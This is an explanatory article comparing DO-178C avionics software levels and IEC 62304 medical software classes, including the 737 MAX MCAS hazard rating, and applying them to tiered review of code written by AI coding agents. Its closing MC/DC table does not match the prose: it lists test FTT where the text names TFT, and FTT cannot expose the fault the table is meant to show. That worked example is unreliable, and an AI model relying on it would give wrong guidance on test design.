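# Software assurance levels in avionics and medical devices, and what they teach about reviewing AI-written code

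## Background: failure severity, software levels and code written by agents

A software assurance level determines how thoroughly developers must check a piece of software before anyone relies on it. In civil aviation and medicine, engineers choose the level according to how much harm a failure could do, so code that helps to fly the aircraft gets far more checking than code that runs the seat-back films. The two main schemes are DO-178C, for software on board aircraft, with levels A to E, and IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), for software in medical devices, with classes A to C. Ordinary software, such as a web shop or a payroll system, rarely has such a scheme. Companies mostly check it by having a colleague read each change, which is harder to keep up now that AI systems write much of the code.

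### Hazard, harm, severity, likelihood and risk

Boiling water in a kettle on a kitchen counter is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and the harm is the scald that someone might suffer. Safety engineers distinguish a hazard from a hazardous situation, which IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the amendment to the medical standard, defines as circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a hazard. The kettle is only a hazard while the kitchen is empty, but there is a hazardous situation once a toddler reaches for the cord.

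Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, likelihood is how probable it is, and risk combines the two. Pushing a kettle of hot water to the back of the counter makes a scald less likely and so lowers the risk, but a toddler who still reaches it will be burned just as badly. Reducing the severity requires less water or cooler water. These are roughly the definitions in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, from which the IEC took its own.

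A small program that cuts a kettle's heater when the water boils cannot scald anyone by itself. It can do harm only through the kettle, so nobody can tell how dangerous a piece of software is without knowing what it is attached to. Aviation engineers therefore rate failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft caused by one or more failures, such as a cockpit display showing the wrong altitude. The rating depends on the effect on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers.

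### What verification means

Verification means showing that software meets its requirements. It starts with a requirement that someone can check, for instance that a kettle's heater must switch off within five seconds of the water boiling. Developers then test the program by boiling water and timing the cut-off. They also review it, which means that a person reads the code and looks for problems the tests would miss, such as code that mishandles a missing reading from the temperature sensor.

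Traceability is a written record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that exercise that code. Reviewers can follow the record from requirements to tests to find requirements that nobody tested, and from code back to requirements to find code that nobody asked for. Rigor means how much of all this work a project must do, by what methods and with how much documentation.

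Verification does not check whether the requirement was the right one. A kettle may cut out in five seconds every time, as required, and still be a poor choice for a nursery. Engineers check for this through validation, which IEC 62304 does not cover.

### DO-178C and its standing in aviation

RTCA and EUROCAE write the aviation document together. RTCA, formerly the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, is an American non-profit organisation that published the document as DO-178C on 13 December 2011. EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, issued it as ED-12C in January 2012. Regulators treat the two versions as equivalent.

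The original DO-178 classed software as critical, essential or non-essential, and DO-178A used levels 1 to 3. DO-178B introduced the current letters, and DO-178C kept them. The older schemes still matter because approved software stays in use and is reused in new installations. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore publishes a conversion table. Under it, software built to the old level 2 can be used where the new aircraft needs level B, C or D, but not level A.

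DO-178C is a voluntary standard for showing that software complies with the airworthiness regulations, which an aircraft must meet by law before it can fly passengers. The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), recognizes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. A company may propose another way, but if it uses DO-178C, it must follow the circular in all applicable respects. The European regulator's near-identical text, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), states that an alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA must approve it for the product in question. Few applicants are likely to choose to make that case when an accepted route exists, so DO-178C is the default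 in practice.

The guidance consists of objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows a project has met them, rather than rules on how to write code. For example, one objective is that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, the detailed ones from which programmers work. Reviewing the code against those requirements can meet this objective, and the review records are evidence. The applicant must satisfy every objective attached to its software level and give the regulator the supporting records on request. According to the FAA, the system safety process assigns a minimum level for each function based on the severity of its failure conditions, so the software team does not choose the level itself.

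Before changing approved software, the developer carries out a change impact analysis to establish what the change affects and what verification it needs. Avionics engineers have therefore long had to justify how much re-checking an edit needs, although the system's safety assessment has already fixed the software level they work within.

### IEC 62304 and its standing in medicine

The IEC published the first edition of its standard on 9 May 2006 (IEC, 2006). The joint working group that drafted it came from an IEC subcommittee on medical electrical equipment and a committee on quality management at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current text, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), combines that edition with a June 2015 amendment, which added rules for older software already on the market and made the classification more risk-based.

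IEC 62304 is a process standard. It divides the life of a program into processes such as development, maintenance and problem resolution, and divides those into activities and tasks. A manufacturer complies by carrying out all the tasks that apply to the software's safety class, and an assessor judges this from the documentation. The manufacturer decides much else, including who does which task, what the documents look like and which development model the team follows. The standard covers software that is part of a device and software that is itself a device, and it counts indirect harm. For example, a program contributes to a hazardous situation if it shows a clinician misleading information that leads to the wrong treatment. In the 2006 standard, the IEC also ranks maintenance as equal in importance to development, because many incidents in the field are related to servicing and maintenance,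 including inappropriate software updates.

The standard is less binding in law than its wording suggests. The IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use and leaves certification of compliance to independent bodies. Any legal force the standard has comes from national regulators. In the United States, as the regulators' forum IMDRF (2015) recorded, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises IEC 62304:2006 as a consensus standard, so a manufacturer can declare conformity to it when applying to sell a device. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) encourages developers to consider it.

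Sources disagree about whether IEC 62304 is harmonised in the EU. When the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal as "harmonised", products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding law. MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?*, a page by an engineering software vendor, calls the standard harmonised in both the EU and the US. The Johner Institute, a consultancy that follows the drafting closely, reported in July 2026 that the 2015 version was not yet harmonised in the EU, though the institute still treats the text as the state of the art. The institute's account is probably more reliable because it is more specific and more recent.

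The second edition of IEC 62304 has been delayed. An earlier draft was withdrawn around the turn of 2022. The working group then received just under 1,500 comments on its 2025 committee draft, and the Johner Institute expects publication in 2029 at the earliest, realistically. The draft would extend the standard from medical devices to health software in general. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), it would also replace the three classes with two levels, with level I replacing class A and level II replacing classes B and C. German committee members have discussed letting manufacturers distinguish between B and C again within level II, so even specialists who accept grading disagree about how many grades are useful.

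DO-178C and IEC 62304 letter their categories in opposite directions. In DO-178C, level A is the strictest, for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, and level E is for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. In IEC 62304, class A is the least strict, for software that cannot injure anyone, and class C is the strictest. A buyer therefore can't interpret a supplier's claim of "A-rated" code without knowing which industry the supplier comes from. For now, readers can tell the two systems apart because aviation uses "levels" and medicine uses "classes", but medicine will also use "levels" if the draft second edition of IEC 62304 is adopted in its present form.

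### Coding agents and the review of their changes

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, tests and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction. A developer describes a bug or a new feature in a few sentences. The agent searches the codebase, edits files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. It then submits the added and deleted lines with a short explanation, as a change that most companies call a pull request and some call a diff. Automated checks run on the change, and a reviewer reads it, comments, perhaps asks for corrections, and approves it. The main codebase stays the same until someone merges the change, and a later release carries it to users. The reviewer used to be a colleague of the author but is increasingly another AI system, and sometimes there is no reviewer.

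The volume of such changes has grown quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about nine in ten pull requests as AI-authored. AI did not necessarily cause the whole increase. The researchers' preferred estimate, which compares developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, is a gain of 1.46 times. They regard this company as an upper bound for a typical firm because it adopted AI enthusiastically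 and had many new codebases.

The company's volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Assuming that the volume and review figures share a baseline, every 100 pull requests in early 2025 had become 310 by April 2026. The number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviews also became less detailed, as the share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to about 21%.

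Quality did not collapse on the available measures. The rate of reverted changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and the slow decay of code that nobody understands. Many of the changes that skipped human review may never have needed it, or some may have needed it and the problems have not appeared yet. Data from one company are not enough to tell which.

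*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone but their author. Developers with little ownership of the code they were changing got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although caution would suggest roughly the opposite. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those written without AI, and the rate for AI pull requests was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a small number of very prolific people may account for much of it.

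Teams in this position already read some changes carefully, approve others with a quick click and leave the rest unreviewed, but often nobody decided which changes should get which treatment. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may go through without human approval, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. A team that follows this advice ends up with review tiers, which are categories of changes that each get a set amount of checking before anyone merges them. For example, a new sentence on a help page might need only the automated tests, while a change to the login system might need two human reviewers.

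It is hard to choose how to sort code for review. A team could go by the size of a change, its author's experience, whether an AI wrote it, or an estimate of how likely it is to break something, as Meta already does for individual changes. Aviation and medicine sort software mainly by the consequences of its failure, regardless of who wrote it. Software that could bring down an aircraft is level A whether a novice or a veteran wrote it. Should the checking of agent-written code also depend on what its failure would do?

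## How the severity of a failure is decided

To sort software by the consequences of its failure, someone has to work out those consequences, ideally before anyone writes the code. In aviation, the engineers who design the aircraft and its systems do this, so programmers working on an airspeed display can question the level they are given but can't lower it just because the code looks simple. Medical device manufacturers also start from the possible harm, but they use a shorter decision rule.

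### From function to software level

For large aeroplanes, the work is done to comply with US regulation 25.1309, which covers equipment, systems and installations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, explains one acceptable way to comply. Manufacturers usually take the detailed method from two documents by the engineering body SAE International: ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and systems, and ARP4761A, on assessing their safety.

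Engineers begin by listing functions, the things that the aircraft or its systems do, such as slowing down on the runway or showing the pilots their airspeed. They list the whole aircraft's functions first, without regard to the equipment that will perform them, and then each system's functions.

Engineers then list the ways each function could fail. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), the equivalent circular for small aeroplanes, includes a sample assessment that lists three ways: the function stops completely, the main equipment stops but a backup keeps working, or the function gives wrong results without warning. Engineers must also consider combinations of failures, because several failures that are each minor or major can be hazardous or catastrophic together.

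They then rate the effect of each failure on the aircraft, the flight crew, the other people on board and anyone nearby, such as a mechanic. The rating accounts for circumstances that make the effect worse, such as bad weather or a long diversion to the nearest airport, and for those that make it milder, such as a second system that does the same job or a crew that can notice the problem and correct it. This listing and rating is called a functional hazard assessment. The FAA wants manufacturers to do it early, update it as the design develops and discuss it with the regulator. The agency acknowledges that the assessment takes experienced judgement.

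Finally, the engineers assign a level to each function according to the severity of its failure conditions, and pass that level down to the systems, software and hardware that perform the function. Software that contributes to several failure conditions takes the level of the worst one. Designers can sometimes justify a lower level for a component if independent components would prevent its errors from causing an accident.

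The functional hazard assessment sets the targets, and a system safety assessment then shows whether the design meets them. Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work downwards from each serious failure condition to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They also work upwards, asking what happens if each part breaks. In a further analysis, they look for common causes, such as a leak that could disable two supposedly independent computers in the same bay.

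### Five failure conditions and their probability targets

The definitions and probability targets in this table come from the FAA's 2024 circular, and the matching software levels come from DO-178C. Each target is an average probability per flight hour for one failure condition.

| Failure condition | Effect | Target per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | E |
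| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the flight crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 or rarer | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, significantly more work for the flight crew, or physical distress and possibly injuries to others | About 1 in 100,000 or rarer | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a flight crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or rarer | B |
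| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or rarer | A |

A failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing normally counts as catastrophic. Manufacturers do not have to prove that they meet the target for minor conditions, because the FAA accepts that ordinary industry practice achieves it.

Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A major failure condition that occurs exactly at its limit would happen about 600 times, or less than once per aircraft on average. A hazardous one would happen about six times across the fleet, and a catastrophic one would have roughly a 6% chance of happening at all. This fits the FAA's expectation that a catastrophic condition will not occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type.

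No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, regardless of probability. Designers must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. One very good sensor is therefore not enough if a wrong reading from it could bring down the aircraft. The rule allows a single failure to cause a major or hazardous condition if that condition is rare enough.

These targets apply to failure conditions of the aircraft and its systems, not to software, so Level A does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, such as a pump seizing. It treats a mistake in the requirements, design or code as an error, which can cause a failure but is not one. Engineers can estimate from service records how often a type of pump seizes and put that rate into a fault tree, but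 a coding mistake is present in every copy of the program from the first flight and has no comparable rate.

The FAA deals with errors through development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes until there is enough confidence that the system is safe. Manufacturers of simple systems can sometimes test every possible state instead, but that is impossible or impractical for complex ones. A manufacturer whose airspeed system could cause a catastrophe must therefore show that the combinations of hardware faults that would cause it meet the one-in-a-billion target and, separately, that the software satisfies the objectives of level A.

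### Worked example: lost airspeed and wrong airspeed

The small-aeroplane circular rates the display of airspeed for a light aeroplane with one piston engine, flying on instruments. Pilots need to know their airspeed because flying too slowly can cause a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift, and flying too fast can damage the aeroplane's structure.

If the main display fails and a backup still works, the FAA rates the failure condition as minor. Losing all airspeed information is major. Showing a wrong airspeed without warning is also major, as long as the pilot has another cue that the aeroplane is too slow or too fast, such as an independent alarm or the aeroplane's natural shaking before a stall. Without such a cue, both failures are hazardous, and they may be catastrophic if the stall or overspeed warning is also missing.

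For higher-performance aeroplanes, losing all airspeed information may be rated hazardous, while a wrong reading may be rated hazardous or catastrophic. The difference is clearer for altitude. Even in the light aeroplane, the FAA rates a total loss of altitude information as hazardous and a wrong reading without warning as catastrophic. A pilot who sees a blank display knows to use something else, but may keep trusting a believable wrong number until the aeroplane hits the ground.

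In the light aeroplane with a good stall warning, a wrong airspeed reading is a major failure condition, so the software for the main display needs level C. In a small airliner whose engineers rate the same wrong reading as catastrophic, the display software needs level A, even if the code is identical. Changing another part of the aeroplane can also change the rating. For example, removing the stall warning would make a wrong airspeed reading more dangerous, even though the display's software stayed the same.

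### Lower levels for small aeroplanes

Two systems with the same severity rating can require different software levels. The FAA accepts less rigorously developed software in small aeroplanes than in larger ones, even when a failure would be equally catastrophic. Its 2011 circular divides small aeroplanes into four classes and sets separate levels for the main system that performs a function and for any backup.

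| Class | Typical aeroplane | Target for a catastrophic failure condition, per flight hour | Level of main system | Level of backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds (about 2,700 kg) | Below 1 in 1 million | C | C |
| II | Several piston engines, or any turbine engines, up to 6,000 pounds | Below 1 in 10 million | C | C |
| III | Piston or turbine engines, above 6,000 pounds | Below 1 in 100 million | B | C |
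| IV | Commuter aeroplanes, which are small airliners | Below 1 in a billion | A | B |

The FAA derived the target for class I from accident records. Light single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility. System failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 100,000 hours. The FAA assumed that such an aeroplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, giving a target of one per million hours for each. The calculation does not include the number of people on board. Heavier aeroplanes have fewer fatal accidents per hour, so their targets are stricter.

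The FAA also wanted the classes to make modern displays affordable for owners of light aeroplanes. Pilots' decisions cause most accidents in small aeroplanes, often because the pilot has lost track of the terrain or weather, or has too much to do. Displays that show maps, terrain and weather can help, but the FAA judged that these owners could not afford them if the equipment had to meet the standards for airliners. Allowing level C software in the displays may save more lives than requiring level A, because more owners would install them.

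As evidence, the FAA cites a study of its Capstone programme, which demonstrated new avionics in Alaska and, according to the FAA, showed that the four classes reduced accident rates. This supports the decision to make the equipment affordable. It does not necessarily show that level C software is as reliable as level A software, because the benefits of having a display at all could outweigh some additional errors. The FAA's argument only requires that the extra equipment improve safety by more than the reduced checking harms it.

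Manufacturers may not further reduce the levels for classes I to III on the basis of the system's architecture unless the FAA has approved it or issued specific guidance. An aeroplane moves up a class if its performance and complexity resemble those of a higher one, for example a single-engine piston aeroplane with a pressurised cabin, a high cruising altitude and a long range. The FAA lists the 2011 circular as active, and the standards body ASTM (2024) still refers to it in its guidance on small aircraft.

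### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 tested the method. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both crews were struggling against an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could set it off. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel,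 but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes Boeing's functional hazard assessment of MCAS. The hazards Boeing listed included unintended operation up to the function's maximum authority, the furthest MCAS could move the stabiliser. Boeing rated this hazard as major for normal flight, so it had to show only that the supporting systems met the requirements for a major hazard. The ban on single failures that cause catastrophes therefore did not prevent MCAS from relying on one sensor.

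The rating depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, could counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill or strength, and would immediately readjust the stabiliser to relieve the forces on the control column. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off its electric motor. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance.

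Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the fault that might cause it. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose going down. In the accidents, the wrong sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's simulations included none of these, and the safety assessment the NTSB reviewed did not mention them.

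On the Lion Air flight, the crew countered all but the last few of more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in six minutes. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was still out of balance. The motor appears from the recorded data to have been on again shortly before the final nose-down movement. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault and landed safely, but only after several automatic movements and some experimenting with the switches. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

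MCAS had also evolved during development from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system", according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel that the FAA convened. Boeing designed MCAS for steep, high-speed turns and later modified it to act at low speeds too. Boeing reconsidered the hazard rating after revising MCAS in March 2016. Pilots evaluated the new version in a simulator that reproduces the aircraft's motion, and Boeing again rated the hazard as major.

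Boeing therefore went wrong in rating the effect of the failure, specifically in assuming how pilots would respond. It had listed the function and the relevant failure, and it applied the requirements for the rating it chose. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts would affect the pilots' responses. The NTSB based this on preliminary accident reports and did not say which rating would have been correct. The loss of both aircraft suggests that the rating should have been higher than major.

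Checking the code more thoroughly would probably not have prevented the accidents. According to the NTSB, MCAS pushed the nose down as designed, in response to wrong sensor readings. A catastrophic rating would have helped, because Boeing would then have had to design the function so that one faulty sensor could not trigger it.

The FAA did not catch the problem either. A review panel found that the agency knew too little about MCAS, and had too limited a role in its oversight, to assess Boeing's proposed certification work properly (AINonline, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). The panel also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for certifying a modified aircraft, but that those rules did not adequately cover cumulative changes, interactions between systems and human factors. Panel members recommended evaluating every change from the perspective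 of the whole aircraft, including its crew. Repeating the rating is not enough. The simulator tests in Boeing's 2016 review still left out the alerts that would accompany a real sensor fault.

The NTSB notes that a joint study by the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The small-aeroplane circular avoids the need for such an estimate. Engineers who have evaluated a crew task and found it reasonable may assume that the crew performs it with a probability of one.

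The FAA tightened its guidance for large aeroplanes in 2024, partly because Congress told it to. Manufacturers that rely on a crew's response should now verify that the crew will recognise the warning and can reasonably act in time, and should consult pilots and human factors specialists. They should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and must not use crew action as a substitute for a sound design. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Engineers may assume the crew will carry out the required action successfully if the warning is recognisable and the action does not overload the crew.

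## What avionics software must show at levels A to E

The stricter the software level, the more of DO-178C's objectives apply. Level A has 71 objectives, level B has 69, level C has 62, level D has 26 and level E has none. Developers cannot trade one objective for another, so extra testing does not make up for a missing review.

### What the objectives cover

DO-178C groups its objectives into ten areas, which the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists. The table shows the number of objectives in each area, using simpler names for the areas.

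| Area | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Development | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Checking the requirements | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Checking the design | 13 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Checking the code and its integration | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Testing the finished program | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Checking the tests | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Configuration management | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Quality assurance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
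| Dealing with the regulator | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 71 | 69 | 62 | 26 |

One example is a program that sounds a horn when an aircraft is close to the ground with its landing gear still up. During planning, the team writes down how it will develop, verify and control the software. During development, it writes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. These might say that the horn sounds if the gear is up below 500 feet, or if the pilot presses a test button. The team then writes low-level requirements, which might specify which sensor signals to read and how often. It also designs the architecture, which is the program's components and how they exchange data. Programmers write the source code, and the team turns it into an executable program and loads it onto the computer that will run it in the aircraft.

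Reviewers check the high-level requirements against the requirements for the whole system, the design against the high-level requirements, and the code against the design. Testers then run the finished program. Somebody also has to check the tests, because a test with the wrong expected result can pass faulty code, and a fault may go unnoticed if no test covers the requirement it violates.

Configuration management tracks which version of each requirement, source file and test belongs to which release. In quality assurance, people outside the development team audit whether the developers followed their own plans. The last area is agreeing with the regulator on how the project will comply, then giving the regulator a summary of the evidence.

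Level E software has no objectives to meet, but its developers must still justify the classification to the regulator, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025).

### What disappears at each step down

Level B drops two of level A's objectives. One is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest measure of testing in DO-178C. The other is verifying any instructions that the compiler adds when it translates source code for the processor and that do not correspond to anything the programmer wrote. Level B also requires independence, meaning a check by someone other than the developer, for fewer of the remaining objectives.

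Moving from level B to level C removes seven objectives. Reviewers no longer have to confirm that the high-level requirements, low-level requirements and architecture suit the aircraft's computer, for instance its memory and speed, or that the low-level requirements, architecture and source code can be verified. The seventh is decision coverage, a less strict measure of testing than MC/DC. Testers at level C still have to show that the finished program works on the aircraft's computer, so they should find any mismatch, but later and probably at greater expense.

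Moving from level C to level D removes 36 objectives, more than half of level C's total. Of the 36 removed, 25 concern verification. Developers of level D software do not have to show that they wrote low-level requirements, and nobody has to review the source code. The only remaining check on the design is that any partitioning works, meaning that a fault in one component cannot corrupt another or starve it of resources. Developers do not have to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, or show that the test procedures and results are correct. Objectives for planning fall from seven to two, and those for quality assurance from five to two.

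Assessors at level D therefore look mainly at what the program should do and whether it does it, with little attention to how it works inside. The FAA counts the design description and source code as part of the type design data, the records that define the approved product, for software at level C and above but not at level D.

A large drop here seems reasonable, because the worst failure of level D software should have only a minor effect. The reasons for dropping 36 objectives, and these 36 in particular, are less clear. *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C. It found that, in most cases, neither the standard nor its official supporting material explains why a given set of objectives is enough for a given level. Members of the committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were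 needed, but agreed little on why, and even less on why objectives were assigned to particular levels.

Experts therefore placed the gap between C and D by judgement, with no calculation to support it. Holloway and Graydon think the overall argument is reasonable, but that whether the evidence is enough depends on the details of a project. Someone designing review tiers for other software can use the numbers to see where experienced engineers settled, but not as a formula for drawing the lines elsewhere.

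### What level D still requires

Level D software still needs considerable checking. Developers must write high-level requirements, and reviewers must check that these are accurate and consistent, comply with the system's requirements, and can be traced back to them. Developers must also tell the people responsible for the system's safety about derived requirements, which are ones the software team adds itself, such as a limit on how often the horn may sound. The safety engineers need to know about these because the original hazard assessment could not have considered them.

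Testers must show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, works on the aircraft's computer, and is robust, meaning that it copes with abnormal inputs such as a missing sensor signal. They must also show that they have tested every high-level requirement. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists robustness testing only from level C upwards, but Holloway and Graydon, who cite the objectives one by one, include it at level D as well. Holloway and Graydon are probably right, and the difference may arise because level C adds robustness tests against the low-level requirements.

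All six objectives for configuration management apply at level D. Developers must:

- label every version of every item under control;
- keep baselines, which are fixed reference versions that later work can be traced to;
- record problems, and control and review changes;
- archive releases so that they can retrieve them later;
- control which program gets loaded onto the aircraft;
- control the tools that build the program, since a different version of a compiler can produce a different program from the same source code.

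Holloway and Graydon explain what would go wrong without each of these controls. For example, without problem reports, someone could notice a fault and nobody would fix it. But developers do not have to apply every control to every document, and the controls on some documents are looser at lower levels, so the same six objectives can mean less work at level D than at level A.

Most companies rely on a colleague reading each change, but level D does not require this. It does require developers to write requirements, test each one, and keep a controlled record of every change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests in April 2026 had no human reviewer. A team that stops reading its code without meeting level D's requirements for testing and records has less assurance than level D provides.

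### Traceability from requirement to code and test

Developers at level D link each high-level requirement to the system requirement it came from and to the tests that check it. At level C and above, they also link each low-level requirement to the high-level requirement it came from, to the source code that implements it, and to its own tests.

A team must be able to follow the chain between requirements and code in both directions, as Rapita Systems describes. Suppose a programmer finds the landing gear horn annoying and adds a few lines that silence it for ten seconds after the pilot presses any button. A reviewer will find no requirement for those lines. The team must then either delete them or write a derived requirement and report it to the safety engineers, who can judge whether ten seconds of silence near the ground is dangerous.

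Some derived requirements are unavoidable, because developers almost always have to make decisions that the top-level specification does not settle. If developers leave these undocumented, testers who work from the requirements will have no reason to test the code that implements them, and the test records will still look complete.

Traceability also depends on the quality of the requirements at the top of the chain. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C is designed to show that software correctly implements the system engineers' requirements. If those requirements are dangerous, a team can follow DO-178C faithfully and still produce dangerous software, as with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. In aviation, a separate safety process is supposed to catch bad requirements. Holloway and Graydon therefore warn that DO-178C alone would not serve communities in which software developers usually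 write their own requirements. Most ordinary software teams work this way, including many that give their requirements to a coding agent in a few sentences.

### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures which parts of the code run during tests written from the requirements. A tool or an analyst records this as the tests run. If some code is never exercised, the team has to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong in the program.

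Requirements-based tests are not enough because testers do not know how the programmer wrote the code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001), a NASA guide to DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, gives the example of software that monitors a traffic light. One programmer might detect red by checking that the red lamp is on, and another by checking that the green and yellow lamps are both off. Both programs work as long as exactly one lamp is always lit, but if a power failure turns off all the lamps, the second program reports a red light. A tester who only tries each colour in turn would not see the difference.

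DO-178C uses three measures of structural coverage, and each higher level keeps those of the levels below it:

- Statement coverage, from level C upwards, means that the tests have run every statement at least once.
- Decision coverage, from level B upwards, means that every decision, such as whether to sound the horn, has come out both true and false.
- MC/DC, at level A, means that the tests have also shown that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

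Level C also requires tests to exercise the ways components pass data and control to each other. A component that works correctly alone may still fail when another component sends it a height in metres instead of feet.

### A worked example: (a AND b) OR c

The horn's decision has the form "(a AND b) OR c", where a means the gear is up, b means the aircraft is below 500 feet, and c means the pilot is pressing the test button. Testers can write each test as three letters, T for true and F for false, so TTF is a test with the gear up, the aircraft low and the button not pressed.

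TTF alone gives statement coverage, because it makes the decision true and the program then runs the statement that sounds the horn. This is a weak test, because it would still pass if the programmer had typed OR instead of AND. Hayhurst and colleagues regard statement coverage as a minimal requirement at best.

Adding TFF gives decision coverage, because the decision has now been both true and false. In this test the gear is still up but the aircraft is high, so the horn should stay silent. A program that checked only the aircraft's height would still pass both tests.

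MC/DC needs two more tests, FTF and TFT, for a total of four. Each condition then has a pair of tests in which it is the only thing that changes and the outcome changes with it:

- For the gear, TTF sounds the horn and FTF does not.
- For the height, TTF sounds the horn and TFF does not.
- For the button, TFT sounds the horn and TFF does not.

If the programmer forgot the height and wrote "a OR c", the horn would sound whenever the gear was up, which is most of the flight. The table compares the required behavior with this faulty program's behavior.

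| Test | Gear up (a) | Below 500 feet (b) | Button pressed (c) | Required result | Result with b missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | Yes | Yes | No | Horn | Horn |
| FTF | No | Yes | No | Silence | Silence |
| FTT | No | Yes | Yes | Horn | Horn |
| TFF | Yes | No | No | Silence | Horn |

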